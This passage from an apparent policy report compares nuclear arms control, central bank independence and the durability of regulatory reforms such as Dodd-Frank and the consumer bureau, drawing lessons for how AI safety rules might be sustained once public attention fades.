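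Two other changes affect who can question a reactor's safety. A November rule limits the NRC's independent safety committee mainly to new designs and other important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Newsroom America also reported that in October the agency shortened contested hearings so that most would finish in about a year and the simplest in six months. Opponents of nuclear power used such hearings in the 1970s to slow licensing, so the change may last longer than friendlier officials would.

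The NRC also wants to drop a 50-year-old requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". McDermott (2026) explains in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that the legal dose limits would stay, and precautions would get stricter as a worker's dose approached them. A plant would no longer have a general duty to reduce a dose that was already legal, even if doing so was easy. The agency's chairman says the change removes ambiguity without lowering the standard.

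Fading attention is only part of the explanation. About six in ten Americans favoured nuclear energy in a 2025 Gallup poll, so politicians may have been following public opinion. The nuclear industry also has rich new allies in companies that want more electricity for data centres. Even so, strict regulation lasted for decades after the accident most people associate with it, and the radiation dose limits remain.

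### Radioactive milk

The public paid most attention to nuclear weapons when fallout got into their food. A nuclear explosion in the open air scatters strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body treats like calcium. It falls on grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk store the strontium in their bones and teeth. In March 1954, fallout from an American test in the Pacific hit a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. From 1958, scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected hundreds of thousands of baby teeth. Teeth from children born in 1963 contained about 50 times as much strontium-90 as teeth from children born in 1950.

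Parents did not need to understand nuclear physics to be alarmed by this. They also had a practical reason to learn about the issue, because they could decide what their child drank but not who won an election.

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Public fear was one cause, and the Cuban missile crisis the year before had also frightened the leaders. Underground tests stayed legal because the Americans and Soviets could not agree on how to check for them. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on instruments, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year, but the Soviets offered three.

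The treaty therefore removed most of the fallout but left the weapons programmes intact. The United States carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it. Some of these later tests still caused alarm. *U.S. Agency Under Fire*, a newspaper report from March 1971, described an underground test in Nevada that sent up a cloud of radioactive dust and forced 600 workers to leave. But milk was safer, and the mass protests did not return for almost two decades. Diplomats did not complete a ban on all tests until 1996, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

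### The nuclear freeze

Mass protest eventually returned, this time against the weapons themselves. In 1980, the arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that both superpowers stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Benson notes that activists turned from reactors to Ronald Reagan's weapons programme at about this time. In June 1982, as many as a million people marched to Central Park in New York. Later that year, voters approved freeze proposals in nine of the ten states that voted on them. In polls, about 70% of Americans supported a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected it.

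Reagan opposed the nuclear freeze and won 49 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported it. As with AI safety rules now, many people favoured the policy but voted on other issues. The United States kept building missiles and sent new ones to Europe.

The movement had some effect. Congress reduced the number of large MX missiles that Reagan could deploy, and Reagan began to speak more about avoiding war. In 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap all their land-based medium-range missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives peace movements much of the credit for this change. Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 was probably more important, since the protests had peaked before it and the treaty came after. But Reagan might have responded to Gorbachev more slowly if fewer Americans had wanted an agreement.

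### Inspections that few people noticed

The most durable nuclear controls attracted much less interest. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their civilian material. Officials and engineers worked out the inspection rules in Vienna in 1970 and 1971. The basic method is to keep accounts:

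material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 280. It should have 520. If inspectors find 516, four kilograms are missing, half of the eight that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. At a very large plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1% measurement error would equal 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also rely on cameras and seals.

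The lack of public attention did have a drawback. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would learn their companies' secrets, so negotiators restricted routine inspections mostly to agreed points at declared sites. Iraq exploited this by hiding a weapons programme in other buildings, some next to those that inspectors visited. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) discovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 its board approved stronger inspection rights, which most countries have since accepted, again with little public debate.

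In 1963, President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. Inspections were only part of the reason. American protection also gave allies such as Japan and West Germany less need for a bomb, and inspections did not stop North Korea, which built one after leaving the treaty. Still, these rules have lasted for more than half a century without a mass movement behind them. Governments had their own reasons to want them, since each country was safer if its neighbours had no nuclear weapons.

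### After New START

That kind of self-interest did not keep the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons in force. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

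Those six months produced no replacement. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had turned down a Russian offer to keep the main limits because it wanted a better agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). A source told the paper that no dialogue was taking place. In late September, the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

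Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and made no commitment to reduce their arsenals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). China has long resisted such talks because its arsenal is much smaller. Putin himself said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, according to the same article.

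American politicians had little to fear from voters over this, since national security ranked about as low as AI in Gallup's September poll. More public pressure might have made it harder for Washington to refuse the Russian offer, but it could not have brought China into a treaty. New START also had an end date, so its limits would expire unless leaders acted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has had no end date since 1995, when its members extended it indefinitely. Public attention has sometimes produced restraint, but governments have also shown restraint without it when they wanted the same thing.

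### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Governments owned every nuclear weapon, so a leader who wanted to stop testing could order a halt. Private companies build most advanced AI models, and they can lobby, sue or threaten to move abroad. They are more like the reactor industry, which also deals with officials who want its technology to succeed. But AI companies can move much of their work to another country, which a company can't do with a reactor it has already built.

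Nuclear inspectors can also track scarce materials. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a country can make only with specialised equipment. The closest equivalent for AI is the advanced chips used to train models, because few companies can make them and developers need them in large numbers. But while the IAEA can use the same threshold for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change, a limit based on chips would cover less and less of the danger as programmers find more efficient methods.

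Fallout turned up in families' milk, but many voters seem not to have noticed even the break-in at Hugging Face. If an AI accident became as visible as fallout, governments might again deal first with what people could see. For example, a company could stop its models from breaking into hospitals but keep building more dangerous ones in private.

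## How did central banks keep inflation low with a public that cannot describe their work?

In most rich countries inflation stayed low from the early 1990s until 2021, although few people could have explained how central banks kept it there. A central bank slows inflation mainly by raising interest rates. Borrowing then costs more, people and companies spend less, and sellers find it harder to raise prices. Politicians dislike the side effects, which include higher mortgage payments and lost jobs, so many governments have handed the decision to officials they cannot easily dismiss. For this arrangement to work, voters only had to notice when prices rose quickly. Lenders watched the details because their money was at stake.

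### Why governments give up control

The economic case for delegation starts with a problem that *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates with houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and nobody would if people believed it would never pay for dams and levees. But once the houses exist, protecting them is sensible, and people who foresee this build. The government makes a reasonable decision at each point and still gets a worse result than if it had banned the houses.

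Inflation creates a similar problem. Workers and companies agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and companies hire more people. Surprise inflation also shrinks the real value of government debt. American public debt was about $1 trillion in 1981, so each percentage point of surprise inflation saved the government about $10 billion. These gains disappear if people expect the inflation, because they ask for higher wages and interest rates beforehand.

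Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put this into a formula, which in its simplest form is:

loss = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and b is the benefit from each percentage point of inflation above πᵉ. A policymaker who takes expectations as fixed will raise inflation until the harm from a little more, π, equals the benefit, b. If b is 4, inflation is 4%. But people can work this out, so they expect 4% and nobody is surprised.

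| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost of inflation | Gain from surprise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policymaker free to choose | 4% | 4% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Binding rule of zero inflation | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Promise of zero inflation, then broken | 0% | 4% | 8 | 16 | −8 |

A policymaker who is free to choose the inflation rate ends up with more inflation than one bound by a rule, and no more jobs. Promising zero inflation and then breaking the promise would work better than following the rule, but only while people keep believing the promise.

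The policymaker in this model is competent and uncorrupt, and wants exactly what a typical citizen wants. More attentive voters would not solve the problem, because they too would favour surprise inflation once wages were fixed.

Fear of losing credibility can help a little. Suppose after a broken promise people expect 4% inflation for one year and then trust the policymaker again. A policymaker who breaks a promise of zero inflation gains 8 now and loses 8 next year, so anyone who cares even slightly less about next year will cheat. A promise of low rather than zero inflation is easier to keep because breaking it gains less. In the model, the lowest inflation a policymaker can credibly promise is b(1 − q)/(1 + q), where b is the 4% people expect after a broken promise and q is the weight the policymaker gives to next year's losses. For a patient official with a q of 0.95, that is about 0.1%.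 For a politician facing an election, whose q might be 0.5, it is 1.3%.

### A banker who dislikes inflation more than voters do

In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff proposes appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, and leaving that person alone for a while. He prefers this to a zero-inflation rule in the constitution because, he argues, nobody can draft a law that covers every future war or oil crisis, and officials will abuse any vague exception.

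If the banker weighs inflation four times as heavily as everyone else, the same calculation gives inflation of b/4, or 1%, and society's loss falls from 8 to 0.5. But the banker can leave the country worse off in an emergency, such as a war in which the government needs to shrink its debts and each point of surprise inflation is worth 12. A free policymaker would choose 12% inflation when people expected 4%, for a loss of −24. The conservative banker would choose only 3% when people expected 1%, for a loss of −19.5. The country is then 4.5 worse off than without the banker, after being 7.5 better off in every ordinary year. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, therefore concludes that the ideal banker dislikes inflation a lot, but not infinitely.

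This theory explains why legislators complain that interest rates are too high and then reappoint the person who set them. Once wages are fixed, legislators want more inflation. But they also want people to expect low inflation next year, which requires a central banker who ignores their complaints.

The economist Lars Svensson suggested a different remedy in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. The government would give an independent central bank an inflation target below the rate the government wants, by the amount the bank is likely to overshoot. In the simplest version of the model, this removes the excess inflation without worsening the bank's response to emergencies. Real central banks also have inflation targets, usually around 2%, but they try to meet them rather than overshoot.

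Rogoff takes seriously the objection that central bank independence is an illusion because a government can overrule the bank whenever they disagree. He replies that changing a law takes time and that somebody usually gains from delay. Surprise inflation hurts lenders and helps borrowers, so a legislature will seldom be unanimous about reversing the bank. Even a commitment that lasts a year or two is useful if most wage agreements last no longer than that.

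### Do independent banks cause low inflation?

The best-known evidence is *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared 16 rich countries and found lower and steadier inflation in those with more independent central banks. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, averaged about 3% a year between 1955 and 1988, while Spain and New Zealand, near the other end of the scale, averaged about 8%. Independence made little difference to growth or unemployment. That fits the theory, since fully expected inflation does nothing useful for an economy.

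A country might have both an independent central bank and low inflation because its people hate inflation. Germany is the usual example, since hyperinflation wiped out savings there in the 1920s. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argues that the important opposition to inflation comes from the financial sector, not from society in general. Banks that lend at fixed rates lose money when inflation rises, so they have a strong reason to defend a central bank that prevents it. Posen finds that differences in the financial sector's opposition account for differences across countries in both central bank independence and inflation from 1950 to 1989. If he is right, making a central bank independent may not lower inflation for long where no powerful group wants it low.

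The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* makes the related criticism that such studies may have found only the immediate reason for low inflation. It also questions how researchers turn laws into scores, and objects that many studies mix years of fixed and floating exchange rates, even though central banks had very different amounts of freedom under the two systems.

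Legal independence can also mean little in practice. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found that in developing countries, how often governments replaced the central bank's governor was a better guide to inflation than the law was. More recently, Turkey's central bank was independent by law, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three of its governors between 2019 and 2021. Inflation passed 85% in October 2022. Voters noticed, but they re-elected Erdoğan the following May.

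Britain provides some evidence that independence itself has an effect. In May 1997 a new Labour government let the Bank of England set interest rates, five days after an election campaign that had hardly mentioned the idea. Long-term interest rates fell at once, which suggests that investors expected less inflation, although the public had not become more averse to inflation that week. Still, the economist Milton Friedman, whom Wachtel quotes, doubted that any country had ever had a fully independent central bank, since governments respected the bank's independence only while they had no serious conflict with it. Independence probably lowers inflation, but mainly where influential people will defend it.

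### What households know about central banks

Most people know very little about central banks. In 2014 the Pew Research Center asked Americans which of four people led the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and only 24% correctly chose Janet Yellen. In surveys by the economists Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and their colleagues, only a minority of Americans could identify the Fed's 2% inflation target, and many thought it was 10% or more. Company managers often know little more.

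Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber tested whether information changes people's inflation forecasts. They asked thousands of American households what inflation they expected, gave randomly chosen groups different things to read, and asked again. People who read the Fed's official statement lowered their forecasts by about as much as people who read only that its inflation target was 2%. A newspaper article about the same Fed meeting had about half the effect, possibly because readers trusted it less. Six months later, the effects had mostly disappeared.

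So one number was as useful to an ordinary household as the whole official explanation, but even that number needed frequent repetition. Rational inattention predicts this. Someone deciding whether to ask for a raise has some use for an inflation forecast, but almost none for an account of how the Fed makes decisions.

These results cast doubt on Barro and Gordon's model, in which people forecast the policymaker's choice perfectly. Real households would be easier to fool, at least for a time. Policymakers would therefore be more tempted to surprise them, and it would matter more that somebody better informed is watching. Bond investors do much of this watching, and they follow Fed statements closely because a small mistake about interest rates can cost them a lot of money.

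### When people start to notice inflation

People pay much more attention to inflation once it is high enough. *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges* (Pfäuti, 2023) measures attention by how far people revise their forecasts after getting inflation wrong. Someone who expects 2% inflation when it turns out to be 5% is off by three percentage points. They then raise their next forecast by about half a point if their attention is 0.18, or by about 1.1 points if it is 0.36.

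Pfäuti used the University of Michigan's monthly consumer survey to find the point at which attention changes. For every possible threshold, he divided the months according to whether inflation had recently been above or below it and estimated attention separately for the two groups. He then kept the threshold that fitted people's forecasts best. Nothing in the method required attention to be higher when inflation was high, but it was:

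| Forecasts used | Threshold | Attention below it | Attention above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, monthly, 1978–2023 | 3.98% | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Median, monthly, 1978–2023 | 4.41% | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Quarterly, 1960–2023 | 3.21% | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Korenok, Munro and Chen (2023), in *Inflation and Attention Thresholds*, used internet searches and Twitter posts instead. They looked for the inflation rate above which searches and posts about inflation increase as it rises. They found such a threshold in most of the 38 countries they studied, typically between 2% and 4%. In an earlier version, they put the American threshold at 3.55%. Pfäuti suggests that people may start searching for news about inflation a little before they change their forecasts.

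Other evidence also indicates that people notice inflation more when it is high. Bracha and Tang found in *Inflation Levels and (In)Attention* that when inflation was low, survey respondents were more likely to say they did not know the inflation rate, and they made larger errors. Newspaper coverage probably explains part of this. The word "inflation" appeared 2.7 times as often in the *New York Times*, and 2.9 times as often in the *Washington Post*, in years when inflation was above 4%.

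When a central bank keeps inflation low, people therefore stop paying attention to inflation, which makes the bank's job easier. If fuel prices jump while attention is low, few workers demand higher pay in response, and the effect on inflation soon fades. When attention is high, more workers demand higher pay, and companies raise prices to cover it. Pfäuti estimates that an oil shock raises inflation more than twice as much when attention is high. American inflation crossed the threshold in early 2021, and he estimates that the extra attention doubled the effect of oil shocks between then and the peak in mid-2022. High inflation and high attention usually occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate, but he found similar results when he used regional differences and Google searches to separate them.

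Inattention can also slow inflation's return to target. Once inflation falls below the threshold, people stop following it closely, so they go on expecting high inflation, and those expectations help keep prices rising. Pfäuti thinks this is why American inflation fell quickly in late 2022 but was still above the Fed's target in early 2024.

Voters, then, tend to pay little attention to inflation until it reaches about 4%, and noticing it doesn't tell them what caused it. In 2023, after the worst inflation in 40 years, only 36% of Americans told Gallup that they trusted the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, on the economy, the lowest figure Gallup had recorded for anyone in the job. Yet Congress did not take away any of the Fed's control over interest rates, and much of the public's anger fell on the president.

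### The fight over the Federal Reserve

President Trump then tested the Fed's independence. Throughout 2025 he demanded lower interest rates and talked about removing Powell. On 21 April, after several such remarks, American share prices fell by more than 2%, the dollar weakened, and investors demanded higher interest on long-term government bonds. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. In July, reports that he was about to fire Powell pushed up long-term interest rates again, until he denied the reports.

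On 25 August 2025 Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which Cook denies. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the law allows a president to remove one only "for cause". Investors reacted much less than they had in April, which shows that financial markets do not respond equally to every threat to a central bank. Investors may have expected the courts to stop Trump, or thought one governor mattered less than the chair.

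Cook sued, and a district court and then an appeals court let her keep her job while the case went on. In January 2026 Powell revealed that the Justice Department had served the Fed with subpoenas and threatened him with a criminal indictment. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, responded by promising to oppose any new nominee to the Fed until the matter was settled.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Trump should have given Cook notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). It also held that the limits on removing governors were constitutional, although the government had not disputed this. The majority did not decide whether the allegations, if true, would justify Cook's removal. It also did not define how far the Fed's independence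 extends, as Rugaber (2026) notes in *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*.

The same day, the Court voted six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* to let presidents fire the heads of other independent agencies (Mueller, 2026, *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor*). The ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent. The majority in the Cook case justified the exception by tracing the Fed back to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation had kept at a distance from politicians. The majority also worried that leaving the question open would "sow doubt as to the status" of one of the world's most important financial institutions. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

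The president could still lawfully influence the Fed by choosing its next chair. Trump nominated Kevin Warsh in late January 2026. By June, Warsh was chair and inflation was high. ABC News' *All eyes turn to Fed chair Kevin Warsh and his first moves* (2026) asked whether he would raise interest rates to control inflation or cut them, as Trump had long demanded. Rogoff's theory depends on politicians appointing someone who dislikes inflation more than they do. A president who wants lower rates immediately may look for the opposite, and no court can prevent that.

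So the Fed's legal independence survived without much public understanding, but by a single vote. Its most effective defenders were judges, investors and a few senators, roughly as one would expect from Posen's account. Voters were worried about prices, but that worry protects a central bank only if people connect the price of food with who can fire a Fed governor. Turkish voters faced much higher inflation, and most did not vote as if they made that connection.

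### What AI policy lacks

Governments could face a similar commitment problem with AI. Suppose a government promises to block any model that fails a safety test. A company then spends billions of dollars on a model that customers are waiting for, and the model narrowly fails. Letting the company release it may now look like the better choice. If the company foresees this, it has less reason to build a safer model, just as people build on a flood plain when they expect the government to protect them. This is a reason to give the decision to someone who minds accidents more than politicians do. But central banks have had several advantages that such a person would lack.

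Central bankers have an agreed measure of success. Officials publish a price index every month, and anyone can compare it with the inflation target. They can do this even though the usual target of 2% is somewhat arbitrary, and even though Barro and Gordon admitted in 1983 that economists had no very convincing explanation of why inflation was so costly. Rogoff argues that a rule has to be simple enough for the public to see when the government has broken it. AI risk has no equivalent of the price index. A count of reported accidents would rise if companies became more honest, and a test that was difficult for last year's models may reveal little about this year's.

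Feedback on inflation is also frequent. In ten years a central bank gets 120 monthly figures, enough to show whether it is doing its job. By contrast, suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year under a good regulator and 2% under a bad one. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 90% under the good regulator and 82% under the bad one. After ten such years, someone who at first thought the two equally likely would be only 53% confident that the country had the good one. Smaller accidents would provide more evidence, but only if they have the same causes as the large ones.

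People also notice inflation before it does its worst damage, because they see prices every time they shop, whether or not they read the news. At 4% it is unpleasant, but a central bank can still reverse it. An AI system might cause no comparable discomfort before a serious accident. The closest equivalent so far is probably the run of security incidents in the summer of 2026, which drew little public attention.

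Finally, low inflation has rich and well-informed supporters. Investors and institutions hold roughly $30 trillion of American government debt, so one percentage point of surprise inflation could cost them up to $300 billion. They can sell their bonds within minutes of a worrying announcement, and the government then pays more to borrow. A government that weakens an AI safety rule faces no similar immediate cost. The investors who follow AI policy most closely tend to own shares in AI companies, and those shares may well rise when a costly rule disappears. Insurers would most resemble bondholders if they had to pay for AI accidents, but they could not set accurate premiums for a disaster that has never happened.

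## What keeps a policy in force after attention moves on?

Policies usually outlast public attention when some group has its own reasons to defend them, such as companies that have already paid to comply. When no such group exists, governments tend to underfund the policy, delay it or stop enforcing it rather than repeal it, and few voters notice. American financial regulation since the 2008 crash offers examples of both outcomes, and it is probably the closest precedent for technical AI rules that a legislature adopts in a moment of alarm.

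### The issue-attention cycle

Fifteen years after publishing his theory of rational ignorance, Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls. Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) divides the process into five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** The problem exists, and is often at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events alert the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem soon.
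3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the problem and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering the second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** Interest revives only now and then, but the agencies and programmes that governments created at the peak almost always persist.

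Downs expected this cycle for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves. AI risk clearly has the second feature, because many people use AI or profit from it. A catastrophe would hurt far more than a minority, but until one happens very few people are suffering, which probably affects attention in the same way.

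Downs's example of a lasting institution was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of President Johnson's "War on Poverty" and still existed in 1972. The next year, President Nixon appointed a director to dismantle it. A court stopped the dismantling, but Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981. However, Head Start, a preschool programme that began at the original office, still exists.

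*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) examines 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Activity in most policy areas peaked in one decade and then fell. In the five areas the paper compares, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the paper's first "decade" covers less than seven years and its last more than twelve. Counted per year, activity was still higher after the peak in defence and welfare, but not in transport or in housing, which the 66% average leaves out. Much of the later activity replaced existing organisations, so officials kept reworking what had been set up when attention was high.

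Answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem give a measure of public concern. In 11 of 12 areas, government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern or in the next one.

Research on the news media suggests that the cycle is less regular than Downs implied. In 2004 Dominique Brossard and colleagues found the cycle in American newspaper coverage of climate change but not in French coverage. Other critics say Downs overlooked how one issue can revive or suppress interest in another.

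Public support can also persist after attention fades. Clifford and Lowe (1980), in *The Countryside in 1980*, observed that alarm about the environment had faded in Britain while support for the environmental movement remained strong. According to Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment*, large majorities of Americans wanted a safe environment, but most knew nothing about the arguments over the law on toxic waste sites and left their representatives to decide how to achieve that goal. Representatives can then endorse the goal while weakening the measures meant to achieve it.

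### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examines what happened to ambitious American reforms after they passed. He argues that reforms last when they destroy the arrangements that supported the old policy and change the surrounding politics. They may abolish an agency where opponents had influence, lead companies to invest on the assumption that the new rules will stay, or create groups that would lose if the rules were repealed.

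Companies that oppose a rule can come to defend it once they have spent money to comply. Suppose a rule requires a company to spend $100 million on equipment and then $5 million a year to run it. Before the rule passes, blocking it for ten years would save the company $150 million. Once the company has bought the equipment, repeal would save it only $50 million over the next ten years. It may even oppose repeal if repeal would let in competitors that never had to buy the equipment.

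Airline deregulation worked partly in this way. Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes American airlines could fly and what they could charge, which protected them from competition. Congress removed these controls and set a date for abolishing the board. Patashnik and Zelizer explain in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013) that airlines then changed their business strategies, and those that could not adapt merged or went out of business. An airline that wanted its old protection back had no agency to ask, and its surviving competitors had built businesses that depended on choosing their own routes. Passengers gained from deregulation but never had to organise to defend it. Some people have since called for new regulation, but Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, found little reason to question the reform.

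The Tax Reform Act of 1986 was praised at least as much but did not last as well. It cut the top rate of income tax from 50% to 28%, reduced the number of tax brackets from fourteen to two, and removed many special deductions. *The Promise and Limits of Fundamental Tax Reform* (Mehrotra and Bayer, 2019) describes how rates rose and many tax breaks returned within a decade, although the tax code did not fully return to its earlier form. Congress had kept its old procedures for passing tax bills, so lobbyists could ask the same committees for the same favours. Companies that had lost tax breaks had also made no investments that depended on those breaks staying repealed. The tax historian Joseph Thorndike concludes that the act did nothing to change the politics of taxation.

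Other reforms created defenders who were too weak to help. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was supposed to test intensive aid in a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, its sponsors extended it to 227 congressional districts without increasing the total budget. Each place got so little that nobody fought for the programme, and within a few years the government folded it into another one. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008) describes Patashnik's verdict on the 1990s reform of government purchasing as mixed. The reform won over some new suppliers, but the old interest groups remained, and Patashnik regretted that it had not bankrupted the lawyers who contested contracts.

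Airline deregulation is an imperfect model for AI safety. Once the government had closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, it could keep the reform going by doing nothing, whereas a safety rule needs an agency to enforce it every year. The Clean Air Act is a more encouraging precedent because it depends on an active agency, and Patashnik and Zelizer also count it as a law with widely spread benefits that became self-sustaining.

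### Financial rules after the 2008 crash

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, less than two years after the worst of the financial crisis. At the time, most voters, including six in ten Republicans, wanted tighter regulation of banks. But Congress voted largely along party lines, and Patashnik and Zelizer cite research showing that it is more likely to amend laws that passed over heavy opposition.

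The Dodd-Frank Act ran to 2,300 pages but left most of the important details to regulators. This let legislators draw on the regulators' expertise, and the regulators had wanted the freedom. But it also gave banks a second chance to shape the rules after the public had lost interest. In the first three months of 2011, 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on the act. By September 2013, 280 deadlines for writing rules had passed, and regulators had missed 61% of them. The act had greatly expanded the agencies' work, but Republicans in Congress refused to raise the agencies' budgets by much.

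Two narrower provisions had different fates. One required banks to move some riskier derivatives trading into separate units without access to federal support. Congress repealed most of it in December 2014, before many banks had to comply, in a spending bill needed to keep the government open. Citigroup lobbyists had written much of the repeal's wording. The other provision led the Federal Reserve to cap the fees that large banks charge shops for debit-card payments. In June 2011 the banks persuaded 54 senators to support delaying the cap, but they needed 60, and retailers had lobbied hard against the delay. Voters probably knew little about either provision, but retailers had money at stake in the cap, while no comparable industry stood to gain from the derivatives rule.

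In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which a bank automatically faced the Federal Reserve's stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Senate vote was 67 to 31. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold, had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers, its own supervisors for being slow to act on problems they had found, and the weaker standards. The old rules might not have saved the bank, because the Fed's stress tests at the time put little emphasis on the kind of rapid rise in interest rates that ruined it.

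Even so, much of Dodd-Frank survives. Large banks had spent heavily on compliance and, in Patashnik and Zelizer's account, preferred a diluted law to none. In 2017 the House passed a bill to repeal much of the act. The Senate never voted on it, although Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency.

### The consumer bureau

Dodd-Frank also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices how lenders treat their customers. Its budget comes from the Federal Reserve so that a hostile Congress cannot cut it through the annual spending bills, but this arrangement did not protect the budget from a director who wanted less money.

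In 2025 the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Russell Vought, tried to dismiss most of its staff and dropped many of its lawsuits. Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by nearly half. Vought then declined to request any funding, arguing that the Federal Reserve had no profits to pay it from.

Courts have so far kept the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) open. On 19 June 2026 an appeals court blocked an immediate cut of about two-thirds of its workforce (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash*, 2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* puts the cut at about half of the remaining workforce and reports that a lower court must first review the plan, so the cut may still go ahead. In September a federal court in Oregon held that the new acting director,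 Mark Paoletta, must request the money the bureau needs (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*, 2026). Two other judges had ruled similarly (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026). The administration had already suspended the policy by then, but it had almost shut the bureau in 2025 (Law360, *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*).

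The bureau's own union and state attorneys general went to court, rather than large numbers of the borrowers it had helped. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office credits the bureau with returning $21 billion to consumers in 15 years. Spread over the whole population, that is about $4 a person each year, too little to make most people follow a dispute about the bureau's funding.

### Pandemic preparedness

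Preparing for pandemics has even fewer natural defenders, because nobody can identify the people it will save. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress gave state and local health departments about $940 million a year for emergencies. By 2020 it gave them about $675 million, roughly half as much after inflation. The federal government handed out most of the protective masks in the national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. In 2018 the White House broke up the pandemic team it had set up after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa.

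Organised suppliers can keep a programme funded but steer its money towards the wrong danger. For most of the 2010s, nearly half of the US Strategic National Stockpile's budget went on anthrax vaccine from Emergent BioSolutions, which lobbied hard for the contracts, according to a 2021 *New York Times* investigation. Mask makers had no similar influence over the budget.

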